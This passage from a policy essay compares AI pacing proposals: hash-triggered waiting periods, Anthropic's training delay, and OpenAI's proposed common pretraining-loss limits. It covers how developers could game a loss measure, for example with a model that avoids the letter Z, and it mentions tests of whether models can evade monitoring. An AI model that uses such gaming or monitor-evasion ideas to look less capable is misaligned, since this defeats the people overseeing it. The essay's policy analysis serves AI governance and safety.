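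In the same proposal, the clock starts when the company files a hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, so the company can't change the model later without the auditor noticing. The filing puts the start date on record, as a drug company's application to the Food and Drug Administration does. The wait would begin at 10 days and could rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many copies of a model work together, take longer to find. A company that wrongly claimed a model didn't have to wait would face a penalty. Someone would still have to judge whether a model was substantially more capable, but the penalty would discourage the company from guessing in its own favor.

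Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and Amodei promised to extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. In Lifland's modeling, the postponement to January delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

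The delay looks better as a way of mobilizing people. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability leads. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the delay had helped with both. Anthropic chose the delay without a threshold requiring it or an incident prompting it. It gave its staff work to do in that period and set a date for deciding whether they had done enough, though Anthropic itself will make that decision.

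### A common limit on prediction error

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants developers to stop at an agreed level of pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ, then

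loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ... + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41 percent, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50 percent. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, uses a related measure called perplexity, and his log-perplexity is the same as loss.

He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, though he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to wait at each shared limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

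Under this rule, developers would stop at a capability threshold and could resume once they reached a safety milestone, with no fixed waiting period. The wait would last as long as the safety work took, whereas a period of 14 or 90 days could end before the work was done. But the milestone may be very hard to reach. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on LessWrong, doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to resume. Developers stuck at the threshold for years would be under a lot of pressure to declare the milestone met, much like the pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic over its highest thresholds.

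Developers can at least track loss over time, so they should have some idea when they will reach a limit. But the trend can change suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate and takes less than eight months at the new one, so anyone who had planned safeguards around the old trend would now be years behind.

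### Why low loss and high ability can come apart

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, according to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Developers can change the loss by organizing training or formatting the test differently. A limit on loss could also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

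Kaplan illustrates the first drawback with OpenAI's own models. He compares their loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

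GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

The problem can last for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Developers could have stayed within a limit just below GPT-4's loss for nearly all of that time while their models became far more capable.

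A limit on loss would probably still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as among the best open weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the most advanced companies follow the same pattern, a limit would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. The effect could be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more money and people into everything else.

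Companies' figures also aren't comparable yet. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. A second company's model predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 1,300 tokens. Its loss per token is 900/1,300, or 0.69, so it would already be inside Pachocki's danger zone. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and they seem to be right. Developers could test their models on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters. But someone would have to choose the text and run the test.

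Cheating is harder to fix. A company normally wants its model to do well on a test, but here it would want the model to look worse, which is much easier to fake. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test makes its loss infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. If a company changes its training method for other reasons, it may be unclear whether that counts as cheating. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game, as long as nobody is deliberately sabotaging the score.

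Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while they waited at the limit. A thief could steal these unused methods, and progress could jump if the limit were later lifted or one company broke it. They still support the proposal because they think a temporary delay is worth having and developers could start with a flawed standard and improve it. They would prefer to limit research on better training methods too, and they want an independent referee, which Pachocki's proposal doesn't name.

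According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These come closer to measuring the danger, but they again require judgment. Only weeks earlier, METR's inspectors had struggled to estimate the research speedup at Anthropic.

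A capability score has problems of its own. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that existing measures can usually show which of two AI models is better but not by how much. Someone who gets six out of ten on a math test is probably better at math than someone who gets four, but isn't 50 percent better. The Epoch index has the same weakness, because its creators have to assume how test scores translate into ability, and a different, equally reasonable assumption would change the gaps between models. Lewis thinks loss is no better, and compares using it to measuring people's intelligence by their reaction times.

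This is a bigger problem for Amodei's rule than for Pachocki's. Pachocki's fixed limit only requires a measure that ranks models correctly, though loss can't always do even that, as GPT-4.5 and o3 show. Amodei's rule about "significantly greater" capabilities depends on the size of the gap, which Lewis says nobody can measure. Regulators could choose a number of points anyway, as Congress chose ten years for fish. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but companies would know what it was.

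### What a clock changes

The three rules differ widely on the five properties that separate dates from thresholds.

| | Fisheries law | Amodei's proposed waiting period | Pachocki's common limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the timing known in advance? | Not the start, but the time allowed is | The company knows roughly when training will end, and the wait is fixed | The start is roughly predictable, but the end isn't |
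| Does everyone see the start? | Yes, the agency announces it | Only if the company has to report it | Only if companies publish comparable figures |
| Who decides that it has come? | A federal agency | Probably the company, with outside evaluators checking | Nobody named yet |
| How hard is it to move? | Congress sets the limits, but a missed recovery date can lead to a new one | An agency could lengthen the wait | Depends on an agreement that doesn't exist yet |
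| Is there enough time to respond? | Usually for a plan, not always for recovery | Enough for tests, not for major safeguards | Yes, if developers really wait for the milestone |

A clock's main advantage is that it settles in advance what must happen after the trigger. Once the fisheries agency declares a stock overfished, a council must write a plan, though it can argue about the contents. By contrast, governments could still debate whether to do anything after the World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020. A clock also gives managers a deadline they can budget for.

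Having a threshold start a clock doesn't remove the argument about whether the threshold has been reached, and may make it fiercer, since more depends on the answer. In fisheries, an agency that doesn't sell fish makes the decision, and a third of its early decisions still look wrong in hindsight. An AI company would be judging its own product with a less settled measure. Embedded evaluators could help if they had the authority to start the clock and not only to observe.

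A clock can also be too short. In the invented example at the start, strong security would be ready 18 months too late. A 90-day wait would reduce the gap to 15 months, and Anthropic's 14 days would barely change it. A two-year deadline like the one in fisheries law wouldn't help much either if the company could use the model in the meantime. Overfishing is usually slow enough for a council to spend two years on a plan, but a dangerous model could do its damage in the first week.

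The two kinds of clock would work better together. A rule could require a company to hold back a new model for a fixed period, finish a list of tests in that time, and keep holding the model until an outside evaluator had received the results. That would cover work that takes weeks. A company would still have to start building safeguards that need years of work long before any model set off the clock.
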